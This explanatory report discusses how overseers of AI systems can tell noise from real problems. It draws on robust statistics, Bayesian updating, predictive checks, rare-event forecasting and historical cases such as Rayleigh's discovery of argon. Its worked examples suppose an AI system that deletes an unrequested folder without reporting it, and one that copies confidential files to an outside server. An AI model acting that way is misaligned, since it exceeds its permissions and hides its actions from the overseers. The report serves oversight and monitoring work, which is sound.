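# When overseers should treat surprising AI behaviour as noise and when as evidence that their picture is wrong

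## The question and the statistics behind it

People who test and monitor artificial intelligence (AI) systems often see behaviour they did not expect, and have to decide whether it is noise or evidence that their understanding of the system is wrong. Astronomers, surveyors and engineers faced the same decision about unexpected readings from their instruments long before AI existed, and most of the statistical tools for making it still come from their work.

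Suppose a team reads 5,000 transcripts of an AI system doing office work. In one of them, the system deletes a folder that nobody asked it to touch, then finishes the task without mentioning the deletion. This may be chance, since such systems choose their words partly at random and the team already knew that a run occasionally goes wrong. It may also be a setup fault, meaning an error in the instrument, test or environment that produces an odd result without any change in the thing under study. For example, the script that prepares the test may have pasted in instructions from another task, in which deleting the folder was correct. Or the team's picture of the system may be wrong, and the system tends to delete files that get in its way, in which case it will do so again when the same situation arises.

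Surprising behaviour can come from chance, a fault in the test setup, or a mistake in the overseers' picture of the system, and a single transcript looks the same in all three cases. Chance requires no response, a setup fault requires repairing the test, and a mistaken picture requires overseers to revise their view of the system and possibly their decision about releasing it.

In this report, an *overseer* is anyone who tests, monitors or makes decisions about an AI system, such as a test team, an outside evaluator or a release committee. An *anomaly* is an observation that was improbable given the overseer's current understanding. *Noise* is variation that this understanding already allows for and that calls for no change in it. An *outlier* is a single observation far from the bulk of the data, whatever its cause. Statisticians call a model of a system *misspecified* if no setting of the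 model's adjustable parts fits how the system works. For example, a straight line is a misspecified model of a curve, whatever the line's slope.

In AI the word "model" usually refers to the system itself. A *language model* is a program, trained on a large body of text, that writes by choosing one likely word or word fragment after another. In *training by reward*, developers score what the model produces and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. An *evaluation* is a set of tasks, scored to measure what a model can do or tends to do. *Red-teaming* means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. A *monitor* is a person or program that reviews a model's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags suspicious ones.

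### Throwing observations away

The simplest response to an odd observation is to delete it, and people were doing so in the eighteenth century. Harter (1974), in *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives*, recounts how Roger Boscovich tried in 1755 to work out how far the Earth departs from a perfect sphere. He had five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude, taken in different places. Each pair of measurements gave an estimate of the flattening, so he had ten different estimates. Their average was 1/255. When he dropped the two most discrepant, the average became 1/195, about 30% larger. Boscovich published both averages but wasn't satisfied with either.

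In a paper of 1777, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected to the way astronomers of his day rejected observations that looked too far from the truth and then gave equal weight to the rest. He thought an observation could be rejected only if some accident had made it suspect. For the rest, he proposed taking the value that makes the whole set of observations most probable, a method now called maximum likelihood. Applied to the deleted folder, his advice was that nobody should declare a setup fault unless they can point to it, however strange the result.

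His advice did not prevail. In 1805 Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, which picks the answer with the smallest sum of squared errors. He told readers that if some errors were then too large to be admissible, they should drop the equations that produced them and calculate again.

In 1852 the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce tried to replace personal judgement about which observations to reject with a rule. The user proposes rejecting a certain number of observations, then calculates the probability of the errors with every observation kept. If this is smaller than the probability of the errors with the doubtful observations removed, multiplied by the probability of making exactly that many abnormal observations, the user rejects the doubtful ones. Clerks at the United States Coast Survey applied the rule for more than twenty years. It was an improvement, because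 two clerks with the same data would now reject the same observations. But the rule assumes that ordinary errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and it rejects an observation that fits the curve badly whether the telescope slipped or the star moved.

### Methods that resist outliers

In the twentieth century statisticians developed an alternative, which was to keep all the data and use a *robust method*, whose result changes little when a small share of the data is wrong. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, illustrate the need for such methods with five measurements of a length (6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28). Their mean is 6.29, and their median, the middle value when they are sorted, is 6.28. If a misplaced decimal point turns 6.31 into 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65, far from any of the five numbers, while the median stays at 6.28.

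Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, gave the problem its standard form in 1964. He wrote the distribution of the data as

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

where G is the distribution that the analyst has assumed, H is some other distribution about which the analyst knows nothing, and ε is the share of observations that come from H. With ε at 0.05, about 95 observations in 100 behave as assumed and the other five can be anything. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, a set of lecture slides, derives what this does to the two kinds of average. The mean can be wrong by any amount, because H can lie as far away as it likes. The median has a limit. If G is the normal curve, the worst case puts all of H on one side, and the median then moves to the point b at which (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the share of the normal curve below b. For ε = 0.05 that is a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations, the standard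 deviation being the usual measure of spread.

The median gives up some precision for this safety when the data are clean. Huber's own estimator is a compromise between the median and the mean. It uses a *loss*, a penalty for the distance t between an observation and the proposed answer. The mean minimises the total of squared distances, so an observation ten units away adds a hundred times as much to the total as one a single unit away. Huber's loss is t²/2 up to a chosen distance k, and k|t| − k²/2 beyond it. It treats observations within k as the mean does, but beyond k the penalty grows only linearly, so an observation's pull on the answer stops increasing. On the five measurements with the misplaced decimal point, and k set at 0.1, the answer is 6.31. It would still be 6.31 if the slip had produced 631 or 6,310. Huber proved that, with k suited to ε, this estimator has the smallest worst-case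 variance in large samples when H is symmetric.

A method's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the observations that has to go wrong before they can move the answer arbitrarily far. A single bad observation can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is practically zero in a large sample. The median's breakdown point is about one half, which is the highest possible, because beyond that the bad data are the majority.

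Robust methods also help to find outliers. The textbook test divides each observation's distance from the mean by the standard deviation and flags anything above 2.5 or so. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example, the absurd value 63.1 scores 1.79 and isn't flagged, because it shifts the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. No value could have been flagged, since the highest possible score with n observations is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.79 for five observations. Replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a scaled median distance from the median, raises the score of 63.1 to 1277.5.

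Several outliers together can hide one another, which statisticians call *masking*. Rousseeuw and Hubert show this with 47 stars from one cluster, plotted by surface temperature and brightness. Most lie along a rising band, but four giant stars lie so far from it that they make the ordinary best-fit line slope downwards. Measured from that line, the giants stand out no more than some of the ordinary stars. A robust fit follows the rising band, so the giants lie far from the line. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics, Peirce's criterion is less prone to masking than rules that test one suspected outlier at a time, because it sets its threshold for several at once. An overseer could miss a group of transcripts that are all odd in the same way, because together they shift the average against which the overseer judges each one.

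The giant stars were observed correctly but were a different kind of star. Robust methods estimate G and treat H as a nuisance, which suits a surveyor who wants one length. An overseer may care more about H. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of its sessions and copies confidential files to an outside server in the rest, a robust estimate of its typical conduct will be very accurate but won't help the overseer decide whether to release it.

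In *Robust statistics*, Hampel (2001) puts gross errors at 1 to 10 percent of routine scientific data, so it is usually fair to suspect the instrument. But he also writes that some outliers are "genuine and may be the most important observations of the sample". His example is a survey marker that suddenly seems to have moved. Somebody may have made a mistake, or the ground may have shifted, and it takes extra measurements or experience to tell which. He recommends setting outliers aside for separate treatment. It is therefore sensible for overseers to use a robust method to fit the bulk of the data and then closely examine whatever doesn't fit. Lord Rayleigh investigated a small discrepancy in the density of nitrogen instead of averaging it away, which led to the discovery of argon.

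### Weighing the three explanations

Investigating surprising behaviour closely means gathering evidence that helps distinguish between chance, a fault and a wrong picture of the AI. Bayes' rule shows how to weigh that evidence. Each explanation has a *prior*, its probability before the observation, and a *likelihood*, the probability of the observation if that explanation is true. Multiplying the two for each explanation and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 gives the new probabilities.

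For the deleted folder, suppose priors of 0.90 for chance, 0.08 for a setup fault and 0.02 for a wrong picture. Suppose also that the probability of seeing a deletion like this somewhere in such a batch of transcripts is 0.01 under chance alone and 0.3 under either of the other explanations. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.009, 0.024 and 0.006, which add up to 0.039, and dividing each product by that sum gives the fourth column below. The last two columns add a second observation, in which another team runs a new batch on other machines, with test code it wrote itself, and sees the same kind of deletion.

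| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the oddity | Probability after it | Likelihood of an independent repeat | Probability after the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.90 | 0.01 | 23% | 0.01 | 4% |
| Setup fault | 0.08 | 0.3 | 62% | 0.01 | 11% |
| Wrong picture | 0.02 | 0.3 | 15% | 0.3 | 85% |

After the first deletion, a setup fault is the most probable explanation. The deletion is strong evidence against chance, but it was equally likely under a setup fault and a wrong picture, so a fault remains four times as probable as a wrong picture. The independent repeat distinguishes the two, because there is no reason to expect the first team's mistake in the second team's code. If a setup fault caused the first deletion, a repeat would be a coincidence, with a likelihood of only 0.01.

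If the first team reruns its own test and sees the deletion again, the probabilities become 1% for chance, 79% for a setup fault and 20% for a wrong picture. This assumes that a setup fault would produce the deletion as often as before. More repeats can make the team certain that the effect is real, but a setup fault stays four times as likely as a wrong picture.

Failure to reproduce a surprising behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems. If the second team's batch is clean, the probability that the overseers' picture is wrong drops only from 15% to about 11%, because a model with the unwelcome tendency would still produce a clean batch seven times in ten. It takes around ten clean batches to bring the probability below 1%.

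The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the second setup is independent of the first. If two teams use the same grading program, a bug in it can affect both results. Philosophers of science discuss the same difficulty in terms of auxiliary assumptions, the background assumptions (such as "the clock is accurate") needed to draw a prediction from a theory. In the puzzles over Uranus, Mercury and the OPERA neutrinos, the question was whether the theory or one of these assumptions had failed.

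The likelihood under chance also has to account for how the overseer searched. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per transcript has about a 39% chance of turning up at least once in 5,000 transcripts. A reader looking for anything peculiar would notice any of hundreds of such events, so finding at least one is close to certain. The figure of 0.01 makes sense only for an oddity that the team could have described beforehand, or one so striking that few others would have impressed the team as much.

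The conclusion also depends on the prior. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of exactly zero to anything logically possible, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. An overseer who starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that their picture is wrong, and uses the likelihoods in the table, reaches about 2% after the first independent repeat, 41% after the second and 95% after the third. A test report with no field for "we may have misunderstood the model" has much the same effect as a prior of zero, though few people would write down a zero.

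### When every explanation on the list is wrong

Bayes' rule can't reveal that the true explanation is missing from the list, because its last step rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 either way. Suppose the deletion had been a thousand times less probable under all three explanations, with likelihoods of 0.00001, 0.0003 and 0.0003. The answer would again be 23%, 62% and 15%. These percentages only compare the explanations with one another, so they can be the same even when all three are poor.

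Rescaling discards the number that can show something is wrong, which is the sum of the products. In the original example the three products added up to 0.039, so the three explanations together gave the deletion a probability of 3.9%, which is unusual but not shocking. In the second version the sum is 0.0039%. George Box, a British statistician, built a method on this in 1980. He separated estimation, which takes a description as given, from criticism, which tests whether the description would produce data like those observed. For criticism he used the predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities that the description gives to all the possible data. A tiny probability alone proves little, since any particular thousand-word transcript was extremely improbable in advance. The check is therefore to add up the probabilities of all outcomes that are as improbable as the observed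 one, or more so. If the total is very small, there is reason to doubt the description.

Andrew Gelman and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s into the posterior predictive check. An analyst fits the description to the data, then uses the fitted description to simulate many artificial data sets of the same size. The analyst chooses a feature that matters, calculates it for the real data and for every artificial set, and checks whether the real value is typical of the simulated ones.

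Suppose a team has counted 20 odd deletions in 20 days and describes them as unrelated accidents, occurring at a steady rate of about one a day. The total can't test this description, because the team set the rate to match it. The number of deletions on the busiest day is a better test. If eight of the 20 fell on one day, the description fails, since fewer than one in a thousand data sets simulated from it would contain a day that bad. This result doesn't identify what links the deletions, which could be a change to the test code, an update to the model or a run of peculiar tasks.

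A predictive check uses the same data for fitting and checking, which makes it less likely to flag a poor fit. Holding some data back from the fitting step fixes this. It is harder to fix the problem that someone has to choose which feature of the data to check. A team that never thinks to sort its deletions by date will miss the bad day. Still, unlike a comparison of listed explanations, a predictive check can show that none of them fits, even if nobody has thought of the right one yet.

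### When an inquiry is worth its cost

Investigation takes time, and most oddities are nothing. Let p be the probability that an anomaly points to a problem that an inquiry would catch, C the cost of the inquiry, and L the loss that catching the problem would avoid. Ignoring the anomaly costs pL on average. Investigating it costs C. The inquiry is worthwhile when

p > C / L

Suppose a week of two engineers' time costs $20,000 and an undetected tendency to delete customers' files would cost $2 million. The threshold for investigating is then 1%, well below the 15% in the worked example and below even the original prior of 2%. If the avoidable loss is only $100,000, the threshold rises to 20%, and the first deletion alone does not justify the week. But a second batch on independent machines might cost $1,000, and it would either raise the 15% to 85% or lower it to 11%. Overseers should therefore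 run cheap tests that separate the explanations before they commit engineers to a full investigation.

L covers only the loss that an inquiry can still prevent. If the harm is already done, L is small however bad the harm was, and if the inquiry would miss the problem half the time, L is half as large. Overseers often underestimate p, because finding a fault in the setup is useful too, as well as finding that their picture of the model is wrong. A fault that produces false alarms today may also be hiding real failures. After the first deletion, the probability of either a fault or a wrong picture was 77%.

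The rule gives less guidance when the possible loss is enormous, because the threshold is then close to zero and every anomaly qualifies. A team whose monitor raises fifty flags in a morning cannot investigate them all, so it does better to rank them by pL/C and work down the list. The ranking depends on estimates of p for events that the team may have seen only once or never.

### Behaviour too rare for the tests

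Surgeons have a rule of thumb for how likely a complication could still be when they have not yet had one, and it also applies to clean tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to the profession. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean record. For 1,000 tests with no cases, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

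That is a weak guarantee for software with millions of users. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, so 99 test teams out of 100 would report a clean result even if they all did their job properly. In ten million uses, the same behaviour should occur about 100 times. A team would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once beforehand. If a single odd transcript does appear in 1,000 tests, it is much more likely to come from a behaviour with a rate near one in 1,000 than from one a hundred times rarer. A rate of one in 1,000 means 10,000 cases in ten million uses.

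*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound in a decision rule out of caution may backfire, because an upper bound is not an estimate and further calculations treat it as one. If the true rate were 0.3%, ten million uses would bring 30,000 cases. A team that plans for that many failures of every kind it has never observed will put its effort in the wrong places. The paper advises being more "candid than conservative" by putting everything known about the event into the prior and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision. This advice may be hard to apply to AI systems, because little may be known about an event that nobody has seen.

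Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an evaluation typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A single answer to a query is either acceptable or not, but evaluators can learn more from each query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that it draws out the bad behaviour on any one try. This probability is often small but not zero, even for queries that the model nearly always refuses. Two queries that both look safe after one try may have elicitation probabilities that differ a thousandfold.

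Jones and colleagues measure this probability p for every query in the test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the highest values. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, as extreme value theory predicts for a wide class of distributions. They fit a line to only the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the worst query in a set far larger than the test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time.

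They also tried a more conventional approach, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from that. Across their tests of the worst query, it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the line through the top ten. The bulk of the data was misleading about the extreme scores, which were the ones that mattered. The line through the top ten does well by ignoring nearly everything except the most extreme observations, whose influence a robust method is designed to limit.

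The line is fitted to only ten data points, so a different draw of test queries can shift it. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers did, only more of them. If users start giving the model tasks that no tester thought of, the line will no longer describe the queries the model receives, and the first sign of this may be one odd transcript among thousands.

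## Rayleigh's nitrogen: a small discrepancy that revealed argon

In 1892 the English physicist Lord Rayleigh found that his measurements of nitrogen differed depending on which of two ways he had prepared the gas. Measurements made in the same way agreed with each other, so none was an outlier. It took about three years to trace the discrepancy to argon, a then-unknown element that makes up nearly 1% of the air.

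Rayleigh was trying to measure the densities of the common gases as accurately as he could. To get nitrogen, he bubbled air through liquid ammonia and passed it through a red-hot tube, where the oxygen in the air combined with the hydrogen in the ammonia to form water. He then removed the water and the leftover ammonia. The first few samples had nearly the same weight, and he thought the work was complete. In *Argon*, his 1895 lecture on the discovery, he recalled deciding that he ought to try the older method too, in which red-hot copper takes up the oxygen. He expected the same answer, but the gas from the copper method was heavier by about one part in a thousand, and repeating the measurements only made the difference clearer.

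Rayleigh at first regarded the discrepancy "only with disgust and impatience". In *Density of Nitrogen*, a letter published in *Nature* in September 1892, he described both methods, listed the faults he had already looked for, and asked chemists to suggest a cause. Leftover oxygen would make the copper gas too heavy, but oxygen is only slightly denser than nitrogen, so it would have to make up around 1% of the gas, and a chemical test found none. Hydrogen was a more likely cause. It is so light that about a tenth of a percent of it in the ammonia gas would explain the gap, and the hot copper oxide that was supposed to burn it off might have missed such a small amount. To test this, Rayleigh added one or two thousandths of hydrogen to the heavier gas before it went through the furnace. The weight did not change, which showed that the copper oxide was removing the hydrogen.

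### Making the gap larger

Several chemists wrote to suggest that some of the nitrogen from the ammonia had split into single atoms, which would make the gas lighter. None of the replies settled the matter. Rayleigh said one's instinct is to try to get rid of a discrepancy, but he next did the opposite, because he thought it better to "magnify a small discrepancy with a view to finding out the explanation".

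To do this, he needed a guess about where the difference came from. In the ammonia method, only about a seventh of the nitrogen came from the ammonia and the rest from the air, as in the copper method. If the ammonia was responsible, the difference should become about seven times as large when he replaced the air with pure oxygen, so that all the nitrogen came from ammonia. It grew from roughly one part in 1,000 to about one in 200. Rayleigh called this a fivefold increase, which is reasonably close to sevenfold given how rounded the first figure was.

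The larger gap was easier to measure and made leftover oxygen a much worse explanation. In an April 1894 paper, reprinted in his *Scientific Papers* (1903), Rayleigh calculated that oxygen would now have to make up a thirtieth of the heavier gas to explain the gap. That would be about a sixth of all the oxygen in the original air, far more than the hot copper could have missed.

Rayleigh tested the chemists' suggestion that the light gas contained single nitrogen atoms by storing it for eight months. Single atoms should have paired up in that time and made the gas denser, but its density stayed the same. Passing a silent electric discharge through nitrogen from air or from chemicals also made no clear difference.

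Rayleigh also made nitrogen from other chemicals and removed the oxygen from air in other ways. These were independent repeats, like the second team's batch in the deleted-folder example, because a fault in one method was unlikely to recur in the others.

### Fifteen weights

The 1894 paper gives the weight of each sample in the same glass globe under standard conditions. The fifteen samples not exposed to electricity are listed here by date.

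| Dates | Source of the nitrogen | Weights in grams |
|---|---|---|
| 29 Nov to 6 Dec 1893 | Nitric oxide | 2.30143, 2.29890, 2.29816, 2.30182 |
| 12 to 22 Dec 1893 | Air, oxygen removed by hot iron | 2.31017, 2.30986, 2.31010, 2.31001 |
| 26 to 28 Dec 1893 | Nitrous oxide | 2.29869, 2.29940 |
| 9 to 13 Jan 1894 | Ammonium nitrite | 2.29849, 2.29889 |
| 27 Jan to 1 Feb 1894 | Air, oxygen removed by ferrous hydrate | 2.31024, 2.31010, 2.31028 |

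An analyst who received the fifteen numbers without the middle column would find a mean of 2.30444 g and a standard deviation of 0.0056 g. The weight farthest from the mean, 2.29816 g, is only 1.1 standard deviations away, so a rule that rejects anything more than 2.5 standard deviations away would keep them all. With the median and a median-based measure of spread, the highest score is still only 1.6.

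Robust averages do no better. The median is 2.30182, the heaviest of the samples made from chemicals. Dropping the three highest and three lowest weights and averaging the rest gives 2.30450, which is in the middle of an 8 mg gap where Rayleigh recorded no weights. Robust averages limit the effect of a few bad measurements, but here eight weights came from one kind of gas and seven from another, so no single value describes both.

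The American statistician John Tukey, who had popularised the box plot, reanalysed Rayleigh's weights in his textbook *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977). In a box plot, a box covers the middle half of the data, and lines called whiskers extend from each end to the farthest points within one and a half box lengths. The chart marks anything beyond that distance as a possible outlier. Cox (2009), in *Speaking Stata*, repeats Tukey's explanation for the figure of one and a half, that one would be too small and two too large. For Rayleigh's weights, the box runs from about 2.299 to 2.310 g, so the chart would mark only a weight below 2.282 g or above 2.327 g.

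Box plots can hide two clusters even from people who use them often. Cox gives an example in which most of the data lie near the two ends, and reports that very experienced analysts typically think the data have a single hump. The clue is a long box with short whiskers, which means the data are more crowded at the ends than in the middle. A box plot of Rayleigh's weights has the same shape. Cox points out, in a mailing-list exchange preserved in Verkuilen's *Alternatives to box plots* (2013), that Tukey's own book contained a detailed example of this weakness.

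A predictive check would also have shown that something was wrong. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the fifteen weights would put about half of them in the 8 mg gap, but none of them are there.

The source of the nitrogen, shown in the middle column, explains the gap. The seven samples from air average 2.31011 g, with a standard deviation of 0.00014 g, and the eight from chemicals average 2.29947 g, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 g. Every sample from air is heavier than every sample from chemicals. If the source made no difference, the chance that the seven air samples would be the seven heaviest would be 1 in 6,435. In *The Discovery of Argon*, Spanos added five more of Rayleigh's weighings, to make ten in each group, and found that the averages differed by 23 times the standard error of the difference.

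Rayleigh recorded the source of each sample as he made it, and the ammonia experiments had already given him a reason to group the samples by source. The odds would be less impressive if he had instead tried hundreds of groupings and published the best one. The dates also help to rule out a slow drift in the balance, since the weights went down, up, down and up again as he switched between chemicals and air.

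Sorting the weights also makes real faults easier to see. On 1 January 1894, Rayleigh weighed a sample from air that he had exposed to electricity and got 2.31163 g. This is only 1.3 standard deviations from the mean of all fifteen weights, but more than ten from the mean of the air samples. Rayleigh attributed the discrepancy partly to his failure to weigh the empty globe afterwards. Daniel Bernoulli had wanted an identifiable accident of this kind before anybody rejected an observation.

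The weights of the chemical samples may have more structure. They vary about ten times as much as those from air, mostly because two of the four nitric oxide samples are heavier than the rest. Rayleigh noted that the chemical samples agreed less closely, but he did not explain why. The variation was still much too small to account for the difference between the chemical and air samples.

An overseer with twenty strange transcripts can sort them in the same way, by model version, test script, type of task or group of users, if someone recorded these details at the time. OpenAI could more easily explain why ChatGPT was mentioning goblins once it was clear that the mentions were concentrated in one group of users. The overseer can also try to enlarge the effect by guessing which part of the test causes it and increasing that part. If the model seems to delete files when they block its task,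 the team can build tasks with more files in the way and see whether it deletes more.

### Finding the missing gas

In the 1894 paper, Rayleigh considered two explanations, both of which assumed that the two kinds of nitrogen should be the same gas. Either oxygen had made the gas from air too heavy, or a light impurity had made the gas from chemicals too light. Spanos points out that these did not cover every possibility. The explanation that held up was a broader version of the first, in which the nitrogen from air contained a heavier gas, not necessarily oxygen.

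Rayleigh had good reason to consider this explanation unlikely from the start. He and the chemist William Ramsay later wrote that they had to face the improbability of a gas surrounding everyone, in enormous quantities, without anybody suspecting it. But when Rayleigh asked the chemist James Dewar what evidence there was that the nitrogen in air was all of one kind, Dewar doubted that anybody had added much since Henry Cavendish. In 1785 Cavendish had passed electric sparks through a mixture of air and oxygen until nearly all the nitrogen had reacted. A small bubble remained, about 1/120 of the original nitrogen. He concluded that if air contained a second unreactive gas, there was no more of it than that. The bubble was probably mostly argon, and chemists paid little attention to it for more than a century.

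Rayleigh repeated the sparking with much more powerful equipment, while Ramsay removed the nitrogen by passing it over red-hot magnesium. Both were left with a gas that would not react. They announced the gas in August 1894 and published their full account in 1895. They named it argon, from the Greek for idle.

They also checked that their methods had not created the gas. When they treated nitrogen from chemicals in the same way, they got only a small fraction as much argon, which they attributed to argon dissolved in the water they used. They then passed air through a row of porous clay tobacco pipes. Light gases escape through the clay faster than heavy ones, and the nitrogen they prepared from the air that stayed inside was denser than usual. This showed that nitrogen from air was already a mixture before they treated it with sparks or magnesium.

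The amount of argon also roughly matched the discrepancy. Argon is about 1.42 times as dense as nitrogen, so it would have to make up about 1.15% of the nitrogen from air to explain the half-percent difference in weight. Rayleigh and Ramsay put its share at about 1%.

Some chemists still objected, partly because argon did not fit into the periodic table. Dewar and Dmitri Mendeleev, who had devised the table, suspected that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule. Such a gas should be 21 times as dense as hydrogen, but Ramsay could not get a figure as high as 20. Ordinary nitrogen in the sample could explain the lower density only if it made up about 14% of the gas, and a spectroscope could detect a tenth of that amount. According to Spanos, Mendeleev had accepted argon by 1903, after Ramsay had found several more gases of the same family.

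### Why precision mattered

The original gap of one part in a thousand was about 2.3 mg in a 2.3 g sample. If Rayleigh's weighings had varied by 5 mg, or about 0.2% of the total, he would have needed nearly 40 samples from each method before the gap reached twice its standard error. He might reasonably have stopped after three or four and reported that the methods agreed.

Comparing results from different laboratories would also have hidden the discrepancy. In 1893 Rayleigh compiled the nitrogen densities that he and three others had measured. After corrections, the highest and lowest differed by about 0.14%, more than the gap he had originally found. Anyone who had used the copper method in one laboratory and the ammonia method in another could have blamed the difference on the laboratories. Rayleigh could trust such a small difference because he used the same globe and kept most of the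 apparatus unchanged.

The same problem affects tests of AI systems. If an overseer runs two batches of 100 pass-or-fail tasks each, the difference between their pass rates has a standard error of up to about seven percentage points. A real difference of two points would be too small to detect, even if the overseer sorted the results correctly.

### Discrepancies that come to nothing

The discovery of argon is a poor guide to how often small discrepancies matter, since people remember it for a discrepancy that did matter. According to the editor's notes to Rayleigh's lecture, tracking down a difference between two methods usually turns up a flaw in one of them, often one not worth publishing. Rayleigh suspected such a flaw in the work of the earlier chemist Henri Victor Regnault, whose figure for nitrogen was unusually low. He thought hydrogen had contaminated Regnault's gas, so he left the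 figure out of his average.

Rayleigh's discrepancy was also unusually easy to study because it appeared every time, so he could make new samples whenever he had an idea to test. An overseer with one alarming transcript that nobody can reproduce has no set of cases to sort and may have no way to enlarge the effect.

In 1894 Rayleigh also published experiments on the weakest electric current that a person could hear through a telephone. A coil with a resistance of 100,000 ohms should have made the sound much fainter than one of 10,000 ohms, but it was nearly as loud. He first suspected that the sound was travelling mechanically along the wires, but disconnecting them one at a time showed that the effect was electrical. He then unsoldered the coil in the middle, so that current could no longer flow through the wire from end to end, but the sound was still nearly as loud. This time the anomaly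 came only from an unsuitable coil, whose doubled wire stored and released charge and so let the alternating current bypass the resistance.

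## Uranus, Mercury and the OPERA neutrinos: three anomalies with three kinds of cause

Rayleigh's discrepancy led to the discovery of a new gas without threatening any law of physics. Uranus, Mercury and a beam of neutrinos each seemed to break a law that scientists had good reason to trust. Uranus strayed from its predicted path because an unknown planet was pulling on it. Mercury's orbit turned faster than Newton's law of gravity predicts because that law is slightly wrong. The neutrinos seemed to outrun light because of a badly connected cable. In each case the people who found the anomaly had checked their work carefully, and they could not tell from the anomaly alone which kind of cause it had.

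### A planet beyond Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it several times since 1690, mistaking it for a star. In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard tried to fit one orbit to all the observations, using Newton's law and the pull of the known planets. He could not make the old positions agree with the new ones, so he left the old ones out. Within a few years Uranus was drifting from the positions he had predicted, and by the mid-1840s it was off by about two arcminutes. That is a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon, but far more than the error of a good telescope. *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011) credits Bouvard with the first suggestion that an unknown outer planet was responsible.

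Astronomers also considered a thin gas that slowed Uranus, an undiscovered moon, and a change in the law of gravity at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each assumed that Newton was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Le Verrier sent his predicted position to the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest compared that part of the sky with a new star chart and found Neptune within a degree of where Le Verrier had predicted.

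Galle looked again the next night and found that the object had moved as a distant planet should. Within three weeks the English astronomer William Lassell saw a moon beside it, which gave astronomers a separate way to work out Neptune's mass. Le Verrier, guided by a rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets, had put Neptune about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The true figure is 30, but the mistake made little difference to where Galle had to point his telescope in 1846.

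### A planet inside Mercury's orbit

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, slowly moves round the Sun. *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* gives this advance as 5,600 arcseconds a century, while Newton's theory predicts 5,557. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the excess alone, 43 arcseconds a century, would take three million years to carry the perihelion once round the Sun.

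Le Verrier found the excess in 1859, mainly from the times when Mercury had crossed the face of the Sun. According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, he put it at 38 arcseconds, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb revised it to 42.95 in 1882. Le Verrier first looked for an ordinary mistake. If Venus were about a tenth heavier than astronomers believed, its pull would explain Mercury's motion, but it would also disturb the Earth's orbit in a way nobody had observed. He concluded that unseen matter lay inside Mercury's orbit, either a planet or a group of smaller bodies.

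A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then wrote that he had seen a small dark dot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited him in December, believed him, and announced the planet Vulcan in January 1860. He calculated that it orbited at 0.14 of the Earth's distance from the Sun and had about 1/17 of Mercury's mass. Le Verrier predicted further crossings, which did not happen, and he died in 1877 still believing in the planet. Photographs that Lick Observatory took during eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed no sign of it. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) notes that more than a century of searching has found nothing like Vulcan.

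Other astronomers tried changing Newton's law. Asaph Hall showed in 1894 that Mercury's motion could be explained if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The same change would have turned the Moon's orbit by well over 100 extra arcseconds a century, and by 1903 better calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled out that extra turning.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the excess from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. The theory gives an extra turn, in radians per orbit, of

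6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the ellipse and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Every quantity in the formula was already known from other measurements, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. Hall had chosen his exponent to fit Mercury.

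### Neutrinos that arrived too early

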